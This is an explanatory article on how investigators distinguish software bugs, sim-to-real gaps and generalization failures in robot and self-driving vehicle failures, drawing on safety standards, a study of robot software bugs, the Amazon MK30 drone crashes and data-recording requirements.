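# Telling software bugs apart from learned misbehavior when robots and self-driving vehicles fail

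## What kinds of failure are investigators trying to tell apart?

Robots, drones and self-driving cars are embodied systems, machines that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and then move something in the physical world. Many of them combine code that programmers wrote line by line with a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error, often in a simulator. The learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions is its policy. When such a machine hits something, drops something or stops in the wrong place, investigators have to find out which part went wrong, because the fix depends on it. A programmer can correct a wrong line of code, but if a situation was missing from a policy's training, the policy needs new training rather than changes to the surrounding code.

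In many of these inquiries, investigators are trying to tell apart three kinds of failure. A code defect, or software bug, is a program, configuration file or data interface that does not do what its developers specified. A sim-to-real gap is a difference between simulator and reality that makes a policy trained in simulation behave worse on the real machine. A generalization failure is a policy acting wrongly in conditions its training did not adequately cover, while the code around it runs as specified. Hardware faults and human error are alternative explanations to all three.

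Very different causes can produce failures that look the same from outside. In a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup, and remark that this event "records an outcome, not its cause." The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may not suit the cup, or the motion may come too late. Investigators can tell these causes apart only with evidence from the individual components.

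### The parts of an embodied system

Take a similar invented case. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist reaches for a cup on a table, and the gripper closes 3 cm away from where it should. Between the light entering the camera and the gripper closing, information passes through a chain of parts:

- Sensors measure the world and the machine itself. Here they are the camera and the encoders that report the angle of each joint.
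- State estimation works out where the robot is. The arm computes the position of its hand from the joint angles; a car works out its place on the road.
- Perception finds the things that matter. A network locates the cup in the picture, and ordinary code converts that into a position relative to the hand, using a calibration file that records where the camera sits on the wrist.
- Prediction estimates where things will be a moment later. A cup on a table needs almost none of it, a car among pedestrians a great deal.
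- Planning, or a learned policy in its place, chooses the motion.
- Low-level control turns that motion into motor commands and keeps correcting them as the arm moves.
- Actuators, the motors and the gripper, do the physical work. The camera then takes a new picture and the cycle starts again.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain for self-driving cars, from cameras, radar and laser scanners to steering and brakes. It adds two layers, one inside the vehicle and one outside. The first is the operating system, the device drivers and the middleware that carries messages between programs. The second is the data centers that supply maps, remote diagnostics and software updates. The paper's main point is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. A wrong number in the arm's calibration file is used in perception but does no visible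 harm until several steps later, at the gripper.

Not every machine has separate modules for perception, planning and execution. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts hierarchical systems, which do, with end-to-end systems, which combine these functions in one model. A prominent end-to-end design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

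This difference greatly affects what an investigator can check. If a modular arm's software keeps logs, the investigator can compare the logged estimate of the cup's position with a tape measurement. If the estimate is 3 cm out, the trouble lies in perception or before it, and if it is right, the trouble lies further down the chain. A VLA need not produce an estimated position, a list of objects, a predicted path, or a plan to compare with the motion that followed. Its network computes a great many internal values on the way to an action, but nobody assigned them a meaning. The investigator is left with the input images, the output actions, and whatever data the controller and motors provide. Ordinary code still surrounds the network, including camera drivers, clocks and the conversion of actions into motor commands, and any of it can contain a bug.

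### One miss, several possible causes

If the modular arm moves its hand at 15 cm per second over the last stretch, each explanation could account for a 3 cm miss.

The calibration file may be out of date. If a technician moved the camera 3 cm along its bracket last week and the file still holds the old position, every cup position the code computes is now off by 3 cm. This is a code defect, even though every line of the program is correct, because the definition includes configuration files.

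Or there may be a sim-to-real gap because the simulator left out the camera's delay. In training, pictures reached the policy instantly, so it treats each picture as current. The real camera takes 0.2 seconds to deliver one, during which the hand travels 15 × 0.2 = 3 cm, and the hand overshoots.

The arm may also miss because the cup is glass. If the training data contained only ceramic and plastic cups, the network may partly detect the table through the glass and estimate the cup's position incorrectly. This is a generalization failure, and it can happen even when the calibration is right and the delay is harmless.

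Each story predicts something that the others do not.

| Suspected cause | What the miss should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stale calibration file (code defect) | Stays at 3 cm for every cup and every speed; turns with the wrist when the wrist turns | Recalibrate, and make the software check the file |
| Camera delay missing from the simulator (sim-to-real gap) | Shrinks to 1.5 cm at half speed; vanishes if the hand halts, takes a fresh picture and finishes from that | Measure the delay, put it in the simulator and retrain, or correct for it in code |
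| No transparent cups in training (generalization failure) | Vanishes when someone wraps the glass in opaque tape | Collect or generate examples with transparent cups and retrain |
| Slipped joint encoder (hardware fault) | Stays with this arm; the same software succeeds on a sound one | Repair or replace the part |
| Operator loaded the settings for another gripper (human error) | Vanishes when the operator repeats the task with the right settings | Training, or an interface that rejects the mismatch |

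Every row describes a counterfactual test that changes one suspected cause, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the failure disappears. The tests are easy here because the case is invented and a test with a cup can be repeated. Investigators can't rerun a car crash with one thing about the pedestrian changed, so they depend on what the car recorded.

A remedy for one kind of failure will not fix another. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also titled *Physical AI*, makes this point about simulation: a delayed command calls for calibrating the interface, an unmodeled deformation calls for a better model, and an action that the robot executes correctly but that is wrong for the task calls for new supervision. The team says that to tell these apart, engineers need a record of the commanded actions, the executed actions, the events and the outcomes,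 not just a log of "success" or "failure".

A wrong remedy can also appear to work. If engineers responded to the stale calibration file by retraining the policy on data from the misaligned arm, the policy might learn to compensate by reaching 3 cm in the opposite direction. The arm would then handle the cups correctly until somebody corrected the file, when the learned offset would make it miss again.

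### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Car safety engineers have made a related distinction in two international standards. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. As Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* restates it, a fault can appear as an error inside a component, and the error can in time cause a failure, meaning that the component no longer performs its function as required. The first edition, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2011), already excluded "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

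That exclusion leaves out much of what can go wrong with a machine that interprets camera images. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these failures under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency (ISO, 2022). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls these incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The system works as designed, but the design or the learned ability is not good enough for the situation.

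The chain of causes also differs. A triggering condition, meaning a specific feature of the scene, activates the insufficiency, which can lead to hazardous behavior. In ISO's example, the emergency braking system of a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, although nothing in the car is broken. Whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the trigger, and the system's inaccurate perception is the insufficiency. When the problem starts in one component, that component's wrong result is called an output insufficiency. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly predicted paths as typical examples.

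*The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an older analysis of disengagements, the moments in supervised road tests when automated driving ends and the human driver takes over. Faults accounted for 14% of the cases studied and functional insufficiencies for 69%. These figures do not carry over to today's driverless fleets, because they come from test drives some years ago and a disengagement is not a crash. They do show why investigators who look only for broken parts and bugs could find nothing. Investigators of the 2023 crash in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had to consider that possibility.

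Under this scheme, the stale file is a malfunction, and the glass cup is a triggering condition that exposes a performance insufficiency. The camera delay is harder to classify because the same physical behavior can fall into either category, depending on the specification. If the arm's specification required pictures within 0.05 seconds, a camera that takes 0.2 seconds is malfunctioning. If the specification set no limit, every component meets it, and the specification itself is insufficient.

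ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, meaning mistakes built into the design. It treats the two separately because they require different countermeasures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, whereas ISO 21448 addresses whether the intended function is good enough.

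Learned components make the distinction even harder to draw, since nobody specifies the right output for every possible image. Whether a component does what its authors specified is a clear test for a file parser but a vague one for a network that finds cups. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) argues that ISO 26262 does not cover the functional insufficiencies of AI components well enough and leaves them to ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a later document on AI in road vehicles, covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements together. That seems better for an investigator, who does not know at the outset which of them caused the failure.

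### What makes something a root cause

To call a condition a cause is to claim that the failure would not have happened without it. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) turns this claim into a rule. Investigators draw a tree with the bad outcome at the top and every candidate cause below it, then ask of each candidate whether correcting or avoiding it would have prevented the outcome. They strike out any candidate for which the answer is no.

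Each cause in the tree can have causes of its own. NASA gives the example of a blown fuse that puts out the lights. Replacing the fuse fixes the proximate cause, and repairing the shorted wire fixes the cause behind it. But if the wire decayed because nobody budgeted for maintenance, other wires will short as well. In the cup example, the gripper closed in the wrong place because the calibration file was stale, and the file was stale because no procedure tells technicians to recalibrate after they move a camera.

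People disagree about which causes count as root causes. NASA (2017) limits the term to organizational factors such as budgets, training and management decisions, in its rules for investigating mishaps, while the 2003 overview also included events and conditions. A broader definition suits robots better, in which a root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and which a remedy should target. A contributing factor made the failure more likely or worse, but removing it alone would not have prevented the failure.

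When an investigation stops before finding the direct cause, the same failure can happen again. Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had thruster failures on uncrewed test flights, then similar trouble on its crewed flight. NASA's inquiry named three root causes, the first being NASA's own hands-off management of Boeing. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said earlier investigations had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause" and accepted a fix or an unexplained anomaly.

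The counterfactual rule often identifies more than one cause. Suppose the gripper can tolerate an error of 2 cm, and the stale file and the camera delay each add 1.5 cm in the same direction, for a total of 3 cm. Fixing either one would leave a harmless error of 1.5 cm, so both were necessary for the failure, and the question of which one "really" caused it has no answer. The gripper's narrow tolerance and the decision to pick up a cup at all were also necessary. The counterfactual test gives no basis for choosing among these, so investigators have to rely on the other half of the definition, which concerns what a remedy should target. That is a practical judgment, and an engineer, a regulator and a company's lawyer may well disagree about it.

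The rule gives the wrong answer when two faults are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the file puts the hand 3 cm too far left and the delay carries it 3 cm too far forward, so that it misses by about 4.2 cm. Correcting either fault alone still leaves a 3 cm miss, so investigators who test them one at a time will remove both from the tree and have no cause left. If they suspect this has happened, they have to correct faults in combination.

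Missing evidence is a separate problem. When an accident has destroyed the data, NASA lets analysts call a cause "probable" if more evidence supports it than contradicts it. Defense Daily reported that a NASA review team could not isolate a single technical root cause for the Antares rocket failure of October 2014. The team found three credible causes, any of which could have produced the failure alone or together with the others, and said all three needed attention before the rocket flew again.

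### Where the categories overlap

Code defect, sim-to-real gap and generalization failure are useful categories, but some failures belong to two of them.

The clearest overlap is a bug in the code that produces the policy. The Shanghai team describes software that restyles simulated scenes to look more realistic. If it moves a cup's handle by a few centimeters in the picture while the simulator keeps the original position, a correct grasp label becomes wrong, and the network learns from bad data. If our arm's training data had a consistent 3 cm error of this kind, the arm would miss every similar cup by 3 cm at every speed, much as it does with the stale file. But someone auditing everything running on the robot would find the calibration correct and no fault in the code, because the defect is in a program that ran months earlier on another computer. Fixing that program would not change the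 robot's behavior until somebody retrained the policy.

Failures on transparent cups can also fit more than one category. Depth sensors lose readings on transparent surfaces, and the Shanghai team counts a simulator's misrepresentation of this loss as one kind of reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. It counts thin training coverage as another kind, though other people call that a generalization failure. The facts can still separate the cases. The simulator is at fault if training included glass cups but the simulator gave them perfect depth readings, while coverage is at fault if training had no glass cups. If the real sensor returns nothing usable from glass, more training on the same sensor may not help much, and a different sensor may be needed.

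Human error plays a part in every kind of failure on the list. The technician made a mistake by moving the camera without updating the file, and the outdated file was also a code defect, at a different level of the tree.

Failures can also cross from one category to another as they unfold, because a robot's actions affect what it sees next. An early mistake can put the robot in a position that no training example covered, where the policy makes worse choices and further errors follow. The Shanghai team cites a formal result of Ross and Bagnell from 2010 for policies that learn by imitating an expert. If such a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert would meet, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, its expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount proportional to T²ε. For 100 steps and one error in a thousand, T²ε is 10. If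 mistakes never led to further mistakes, the figure would be nearer Tε, which is 0.1. For example, a stale calibration file might make the robot nudge a cup slightly, and the policy, which never met a tilted cup in training, then knocks it off the table. A correct file would have prevented the nudge, and a policy with wider training would have recovered from it, so by the counterfactual rule the code defect and the generalization failure are both causes of the broken cup.

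## How often is strange robot behavior caused by ordinary code?

Ordinary code causes strange robot behavior often enough that investigators should check it before they blame the learned policy. In *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sorted 885 bugs from 80 projects in which AI agents control robots. In 89 cases the robot moved abnormally, for instance with a jittering arm. Ordinary programming mistakes, such as a variable with the wrong value or a misused library function, caused 87 of them (98%). Because of how the team collected the bugs, that percentage is not the chance that a misbehaving robot in a warehouse has a code defect.

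### Collecting and labeling the bugs

Liao and colleagues selected 80 robot projects with public code that could run on real hardware. Nine were commercial, including Unitree's robots and Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N1. For the rest, the team used citations and GitHub stars to leave out little-used projects. The projects' GitHub pages held 6,813 issues and pull requests, in which people report problems or propose changes, and 17,127 commits, which are saved changes to the code. The team kept issues that had a bug label and a response from a developer, then inspected the remaining reports by hand. They counted a bug only if it had an unwanted effect and they could either reproduce it or see how it happened from pictures or video in the report.

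Six researchers labeled the bugs in pairs. Both members of a pair separately labeled the same 100 bugs by cause, symptom and affected module, then discussed their differences before taking another batch. If they couldn't agree, the other two pairs joined the discussion. The researchers confirmed symptoms by reproducing the bug or studying the pictures and video, and confirmed causes by reading the error messages and the fix.

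The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and the average was 0.769. If chance alone would produce agreement on 10% of the labels, the pairs agreed on about 79%. That is decent, but a difference of a few bugs between two categories may only reflect who did the labeling.

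### What the bugs looked like and what caused them

The researchers found eight types of symptoms specific to robots with AI agents and seven that any program can have. Crashes were the most common, with 170 bugs, followed by display errors with 136. The most common robot-specific symptoms were unreliable output from the AI agent (104) and abnormal motion (89). The paper's text gives the robot-specific total as 316 of 840 symptoms, or 38%, but the rows of its table add up to 348, or 41%.

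The causes split much less evenly. Only 118 of the 885 bugs, or 13%, had a cause specific to this kind of robot, such as a fault in the model or its dataset, or an incorrect physical rule in a simulator. The other 767 had causes that also occur in ordinary software. The most common, with 174 bugs, was incorrect assignment, meaning the code set a variable to the wrong value. The table below adds up Liao and colleagues' counts for each pairing of cause and symptom.

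| Symptom | Bugs | Ordinary programming cause | Cause specific to AI robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal motion | 89 | 87 (98%) | 2 |
| Crash | 170 | 156 (92%) | 14 |
| Conflict or collision | 42 | 35 (83%) | 7 |
| Unreliable agent output | 104 | 79 (76%) | 25 |
| Simulation that violates physical reality | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 |

In this sample, then, abnormal motion pointed to an ordinary bug at least as reliably as a crash did.

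Liao and colleagues instead link unreliable output to inherent limits of AI agents, such as hallucination, and abnormal motion to control designs that cannot handle learning from the surroundings. Their counts do not support this very well, since ordinary code accounts for three-quarters of the unreliable output and nearly all of the abnormal motion.

They also emphasize that causes specific to AI robots mainly produce robot-specific symptoms. These causes did so in 83 of 120 cases, compared with 265 of 720 for ordinary causes. But ordinary causes were six times as common, so they still account for 265 of the 348 robot-specific symptoms. That last figure is the useful one for an investigator, who sees the symptom first and has to work back to the cause.

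An ordinary cause can still damage the policy. Of the study's 139 "machine learning issues", 111 had ordinary causes. Some of those were presumably mistakes in training code, like the one in the program that moved the cup handles in the training pictures.

### Why the share in the field may differ

The study probably overstates the share of field failures that come from ordinary code. The researchers identified causes partly by reading code fixes, and none of their 18 causes describes a policy facing conditions that its training didn't cover. The closest are faults in the model or dataset (31 bugs) and inconsistencies between simulated and real physics (12 bugs). A developer whose robot can't grasp glass cups may not consider this a bug or report it as one. The researchers also discarded reports that nobody could reproduce, and some of the most troublesome failures in service may be ones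 that nobody can reproduce.

The sample covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out closed systems such as Tesla's Optimus. It also includes 57 build errors and 21 compilation failures, which developers would normally run into long before a robot reached a customer.

*RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for the automated repair of robot software, cites ROBUST, a 2024 collection of 221 Robot Operating System (ROS) bugs. ROS is a widely used set of open-source libraries and tools that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. The two collections cover different software, so their sizes cannot show whether robots have become buggier. ROBUST does show that researchers could find many bugs in the conventional software around a robot's policy.

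*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 bugs in how ROS programs interact with one another, with devices and with their surroundings, and examined 121 of them closely. The difficulties included configuration and synchronization between modules. The bugs could affect how a robot received its task, perceived the scene, planned or moved, so a robot can misjudge a scene or choose a bad path even when its learned policy has no fault.

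### Defects that imitate a badly trained policy

A crash at least makes it obvious that something is wrong with the program. Silent defects at the interfaces between parts are harder to notice. In these, code gives the policy the wrong numbers or misreads the numbers that come out. A neural network accepts any list of numbers of the right length, so the program keeps running and the robot behaves as if its training had been poor. Suppose the arm from the cup example has a well-trained policy and one of these defects:

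| Defect | What goes wrong | What an observer might see | A quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong joint order | The robot lists the wrist before the elbow, but the training data listed the elbow first | Smooth motion to the wrong place | Move one joint by hand and watch which number changes |
| Wrong normalization statistics | Code converts the network's output into a motion using another dataset's range | Motions that are too large, too small or off to one side | Convert a known action with both sets of statistics |
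| Swapped color channels | The camera code sends blue, green and red, but the network expects red, green and blue | The arm picks up the blue cup when told to take the red one | Save the picture exactly as the network receives it |
| Mixed units | The robot reports an elbow angle of 0.5 radians (29 degrees), and the policy reads it as 0.5 degrees | The arm moves as if its elbow were straight | Compare the range of each input with the training data |
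| Stale frames | A buffer passes on old pictures as if they were new | The hand overshoots | Log the age of each picture |
| Late messages | Joint angles arrive after the picture they belong with | Errors that grow with speed, or come and go with the computer's workload | Compare the timestamps of the messages that the code pairs up |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that bugs in a policy's observations are hard to notice because the network can still train, and the only visible sign may be slow learning. Its examples include a policy that reacts late because its readings are stale and one that fails because reorganizing the code changed the order of its inputs. To catch the changed order, the book recommends automatic tests and a stored fingerprint of the input format. These are general warnings rather than accounts of particular robots.

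The best evidence from robotics concerns normalization, which rescales training data to a standard range so that large and small quantities are comparable. The network then outputs rescaled numbers, which ordinary code converts into physical motions using statistics saved from the training data. If those statistics are wrong, the robot moves incorrectly even when the network's output is correct.

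The wrong statistics can even reverse a motion. Suppose the network outputs 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bounds in the arm's own training data are −2 cm and +2 cm per step. The correct motion is −2 + 0.6 × 4 = +0.4 cm, a step forward. If the statistics come from a dataset with bounds of −3 cm and +1 cm, the same output becomes −3 + 0.6 × 4 = −0.6 cm, and the arm backs away from the cup. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) describes a similar reversal using statistics from real robot datasets.

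### The parity test

A parity test gives the same input to the training code and the deployed code and compares the outputs. For the arm with the wrong statistics, it could go like this:

1. An engineer takes one moment from a demonstration in the training data, with its picture, joint angles, instruction and the demonstrator's action, a 0.4 cm step forward.
2. The engineer runs the picture, joint angles and instruction through the training code and saves the result of each stage, ending with the network's output.
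3. The robot's own software then processes the same saved data, with the same network weights and with any random choices fixed.
4. The engineer compares the two runs stage by stage. Tiny rounding differences are normal, but a larger one in the processed picture suggests a problem such as swapped color channels, and one in the list of joint angles suggests the wrong order or units. Here every stage matches, including the network's output.
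5. That leaves the conversion back into a physical motion. The training code turns the demonstrator's 0.4 cm step into 0.6, so the deployed code should turn 0.6 back into 0.4 cm. It returns −0.6 cm instead, which identifies the conversion as the faulty step.
6. After loading the right statistics, the engineer repeats the test and then the task that failed.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, made the comparison in step 5 on a larger scale, using recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Tai normalized the demonstrators' actions with the right statistics and converted them back with statistics from a closely related dataset, which somebody could easily select by mistake. This did not require running a network, because a formula gives the error on each axis exactly:

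error = (L′ − L) + z × [(H′ − L′) − (H − L)]

Here z is the normalized action, L and H are the low and high bounds in the right statistics, and L′ and H′ are the bounds in the wrong ones. In the invented case above, the error is (−3 + 2) + 0.6 × (4 − 4) = −1 cm, the difference between +0.4 and −0.6. An engineer can calculate this error before the robot moves.

To test whether errors of a realistic size matter, Tai replayed the converted actions in the simulator. In one group of tasks, all 28 demonstrations succeeded with the right statistics. As Tai blended in the wrong statistics in steps, the number of successes went to 17, 7, 0 and finally 2 with the wrong statistics alone. In a second group, successes fell from 26 out of 26 to none.

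The perfect starting scores are expected because Tai used only demonstrations that replayed successfully with the right statistics. The steep fall is the important result. But the experiment replayed recorded actions, with no policy using camera images to correct mistakes, so it doesn't predict how often a live robot would fail, and Tai doesn't claim that it does.

Tai also objects to treating the wrong statistics as a mere configuration bug, because they determine what the robot does and are therefore part of the deployed policy. For an investigator, this is still a code defect, fixed by loading the right file, without retraining. But the objection matters to anyone who approves a robot by checking its network weights, because the working and broken robots have identical weights.

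A parity test cannot find a mistake that the training code and the deployed code share. It also misses delays, because it loads saved images on demand. Stale frames and late messages only show up in timestamps from the running robot. If the parity test passes and the timestamps show no timing problems, a problem with the training or the simulator becomes more likely.

Sometimes the robot does nothing strange, and the fault is in the code that grades it. *Faster and Better?* (2026) identified 22 bugs in seven benchmarks for vision-language-action models (VLAs). In one task, the instruction is to place a shoe, but the checking program also requires the toe to point a certain way. A robot can follow the instruction and still fail, and engineers who trust the score might retrain a policy with nothing wrong with it.

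### The Amazon MK30 crashes

On December 16, 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the first drone was returning to land after dropping a package when it cut power to its six propellers about 217 feet above the ground. A second drone did the same at 183 feet four minutes later.

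The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, numbered the case WPR25LA063. A copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. The wrong altitude had this effect because the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to an NTSB statement in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). Stopping the propellers is sensible after landing, so the shutdown step may have worked as intended but acted on a wrong altitude.

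Reports disagree about whether rain played a part. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* later reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. According to FLYING's reporting at the time, the rain explanation was already circulating when Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025, months before Bloomberg described the documents.

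The probable cause does not mention rain. The record lists the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), but this only means that visibility and cloud were good enough to fly by sight, which can be true in a light shower. If FLYING describes the final report correctly, the NTSB's final finding contradicts the rain explanation, and accounts of the crash should not present rain as an established cause. The evidence that the software update contributed is much firmer, because the probable cause names the update and both versions of the story include it.

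However, the diagnosis depends on whether it was raining. If the update made the lidar misread raindrops while the altitude software ran as specified, rain was a triggering condition and the crashes came from a functional insufficiency. If it was dry, a code defect seems more likely, though nobody outside Amazon can be sure without the specification.

Neither version requires a learned policy. Even so, OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to "an AI malfunction". In its probable cause finding, the NTSB blames software without calling it AI, and the public accounts don't establish that a learned component produced the altitude.

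Bloomberg also reported that the MK30 lacks the squat switches used on Amazon's previous drone, the MK27. These are metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. The MK27 had two of them and a lidar. According to a person familiar with the design, it registered a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed, so two working switches would have overridden a faulty lidar reading in midair.

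Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She has a point that removing a part does not prove that its absence caused a crash. The description of the voting system also comes from an anonymous source, but if it is right, the missing switches pass the counterfactual test as well as the software update does.

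In March 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration approved Amazon's updates, including changes to altitude sensing. Kudrna told Bloomberg that the company now used multiple sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading could not cause an accident, but she declined to describe how the altitude systems work. DroneDJ reports that the faulty update had increased the lidar's sensitivity. Public accounts don't explain which code or settings Amazon changed to increase it, how the software weighed the lidar against other sensors, whether any part of the software was learned, or what tests it passed before the flights. Outsiders cannot run the old and new releases on the same sensor data to find where their altitude estimates diverge, because they don't have the software or the flight recordings.

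## What must be recorded for the cause to be recoverable?

An investigator trying to separate a code defect from a generalization failure needs to know both what the policy received and what it did, but a log may record only what it did. In another invented case, a robot arm is reaching for a cup at the 40 cm mark on a table when somebody slides the cup back to the 30 cm mark. The hand continues to 40 cm and closes on nothing. The robot saved its policy's outputs and the position of its hand, and a security camera on the wall filmed the cup.

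| Time | Cup (security video) | Picture given to the policy | Policy output | Hand after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | 40 cm | not saved | +2 cm | 34 cm |
| 4.2 s | 30 cm | not saved | +2 cm | 36 cm |
| 4.4 s | 30 cm | not saved | +2 cm | 38 cm |
| 4.6 s | 30 cm | not saved | +2 cm | 40 cm |
| 4.8 s | 30 cm | not saved | close gripper | 40 cm |

Two different failures could have produced exactly this log. A code defect may have made a buffer keep giving the policy the picture from 4.0 seconds, in which case every step was correct for the picture it used. Or the policy may have received fresh pictures but finished the reach it had begun because nobody had ever moved a cup during its training, which would be a generalization failure.

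Logging the number of each picture the policy received would help distinguish a buffer fault from a policy error. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second and numbers them, the pictures from these five moments are 120, 126, 132, 138 and 144. A log with number 120 in every row would suggest a fault in the buffer. A log with all five numbers would mean that the policy had pictures of the moved cup and still went the wrong way, unless some other code had damaged the pictures. Saving the pictures exactly as the policy received them would let investigators check for such damage.

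Raw pictures from the robot's own camera would also help, because an engineer could run the network again on the picture from 4.2 seconds. If the network turned back toward 30 cm, the robot was probably using a different picture at the time. The rerun needs the same network, settings and, for some policies, random choices, so those should be recorded too.

### What each signal separates

Each signal is useful because an investigator can compare it with something else.

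| Signal | Compare it with | What the comparison separates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The real scene, from other video or measurements | A dirty lens or broken sensor from a fault in the software |
| Exact policy input | Raw sensor data from the same moment | A code defect ahead of the policy from an error inside it |
| Intermediate estimates, such as the computed position of the cup | The true values | An error in perception from an error in planning |
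| Policy output | The command sent to the controller | An error by the policy from a defect in the code that converts its output |
| Commanded and measured motion | Each other | A bad decision from a weak motor, or from friction that the simulator left out |
| Timestamps | Each other, along the chain from sensor to motor | A wrong decision on fresh data from a reasonable decision on old data |
| Model and software versions | The approved versions and earlier releases | A defect that arrived with an update from a weakness that was always there |
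| Configuration and calibration | New measurements of the machine | A stale file from an error in perception |
| Random seeds | Repeated runs on the same input | A repeatable error from a rare, unlucky choice |
| Remote assistance messages | The vehicle's actions before and after each message | A person's wrong answer from an error by the automated driving system (ADS) |

A file's fingerprint is a safer record than its version number, since two different files can share a name. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Fingerprinting has to cover more than the network's weights, which were the same in Tai's working and failing setups.

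Random seeds matter because some policies choose their actions partly at random, so the same picture can lead to different motions. The seed is the starting number from which a program generates its random choices, and the same seed and software should produce the same choices again. Without the seed, an engineer can still run the policy 1,000 times on the saved input. If three runs end in the failure, the policy was capable of it, but a stale picture may still have caused the original failure.

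Remote assistance is advice or answers that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. Suppose a car sends a request to pass a parked truck, and the person approves it after looking at video that is two seconds old. The log must include the request, the video as the person saw it, the answer, and the time of each. Without the video, the person looks careless and investigators miss the delay in the connection.

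None of these signals can establish a sim-to-real gap by itself. The arm's timestamps can show that a picture took 0.2 seconds to arrive, but only the developer's training records can show that the simulation had no delay. Identifying a generalization failure also requires training records, because it depends on what the training covered. Developers therefore have to keep the simulator version, its settings and the training data, or at least a good description of the data, for as long as the robot is in service.

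### What a machine can afford to keep

Recording everything takes a lot of storage. Suppose a driverless car has eight cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with 3 bytes per pixel. Each picture takes up 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 bytes, or about 6.2 million, so the eight cameras produce 8 × 30 × 6.2 million bytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes, every second. That is about 5.4 terabytes an hour before counting lidar and radar. Video compression can shrink this a great deal, but it changes the pixels, and a neural network may respond differently to the changed picture.

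The exact policy input can be much smaller than the camera's full output, because many robot policies shrink each picture before using it, often to 224 × 224 pixels. For an arm with one camera and a policy that acts ten times a second, the inputs come to 224 × 224 × 3 × 10 = 1.5 million bytes per second, or 5.4 gigabytes an hour. The camera's full output at 30 pictures a second would be about 124 times as much. The policy input, which would have settled the cup case, is therefore among the signals that take less space to store, at least for a policy of this kind.

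Vehicle makers usually limit storage with a rolling buffer, which holds the last few seconds of data and constantly overwrites anything older. When triggered, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory. UN Regulation 160, which sets requirements for event data recorders in ordinary cars, describes the first stage as buffering in "temporary, volatile storage", which loses its contents when the power fails.

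A recorder's trigger determines which failures leave a record. Traditional recorders save data when an airbag fires or the vehicle slows down very sharply, according to *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders*. They would therefore save nothing when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus and, in many cases, nothing when it bumps a pedestrian at low speed.

China's recorder standard adds a trigger for near misses, which fires when the ADS requests braking harder than 5 m/s². This captures many close calls, but an ADS that never detects a pedestrian requests no braking, so the worst perception errors go unrecorded unless the impact is hard enough to trigger a recording. The European Commission proposed a "time-to-collision" trigger to the UN's recorder group in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. This trigger would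 miss the same errors if the vehicle computes that time from the objects it has detected.

In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of carmakers and suppliers, argue that a truck's last stop, its safety systems and sudden deceleration are unreliable signs of a crash. They also consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger if recordings have to be kept for several months. These objections are fair for crashes, but someone investigating a near miss needs recordings of the events that a good crash detector ignores.

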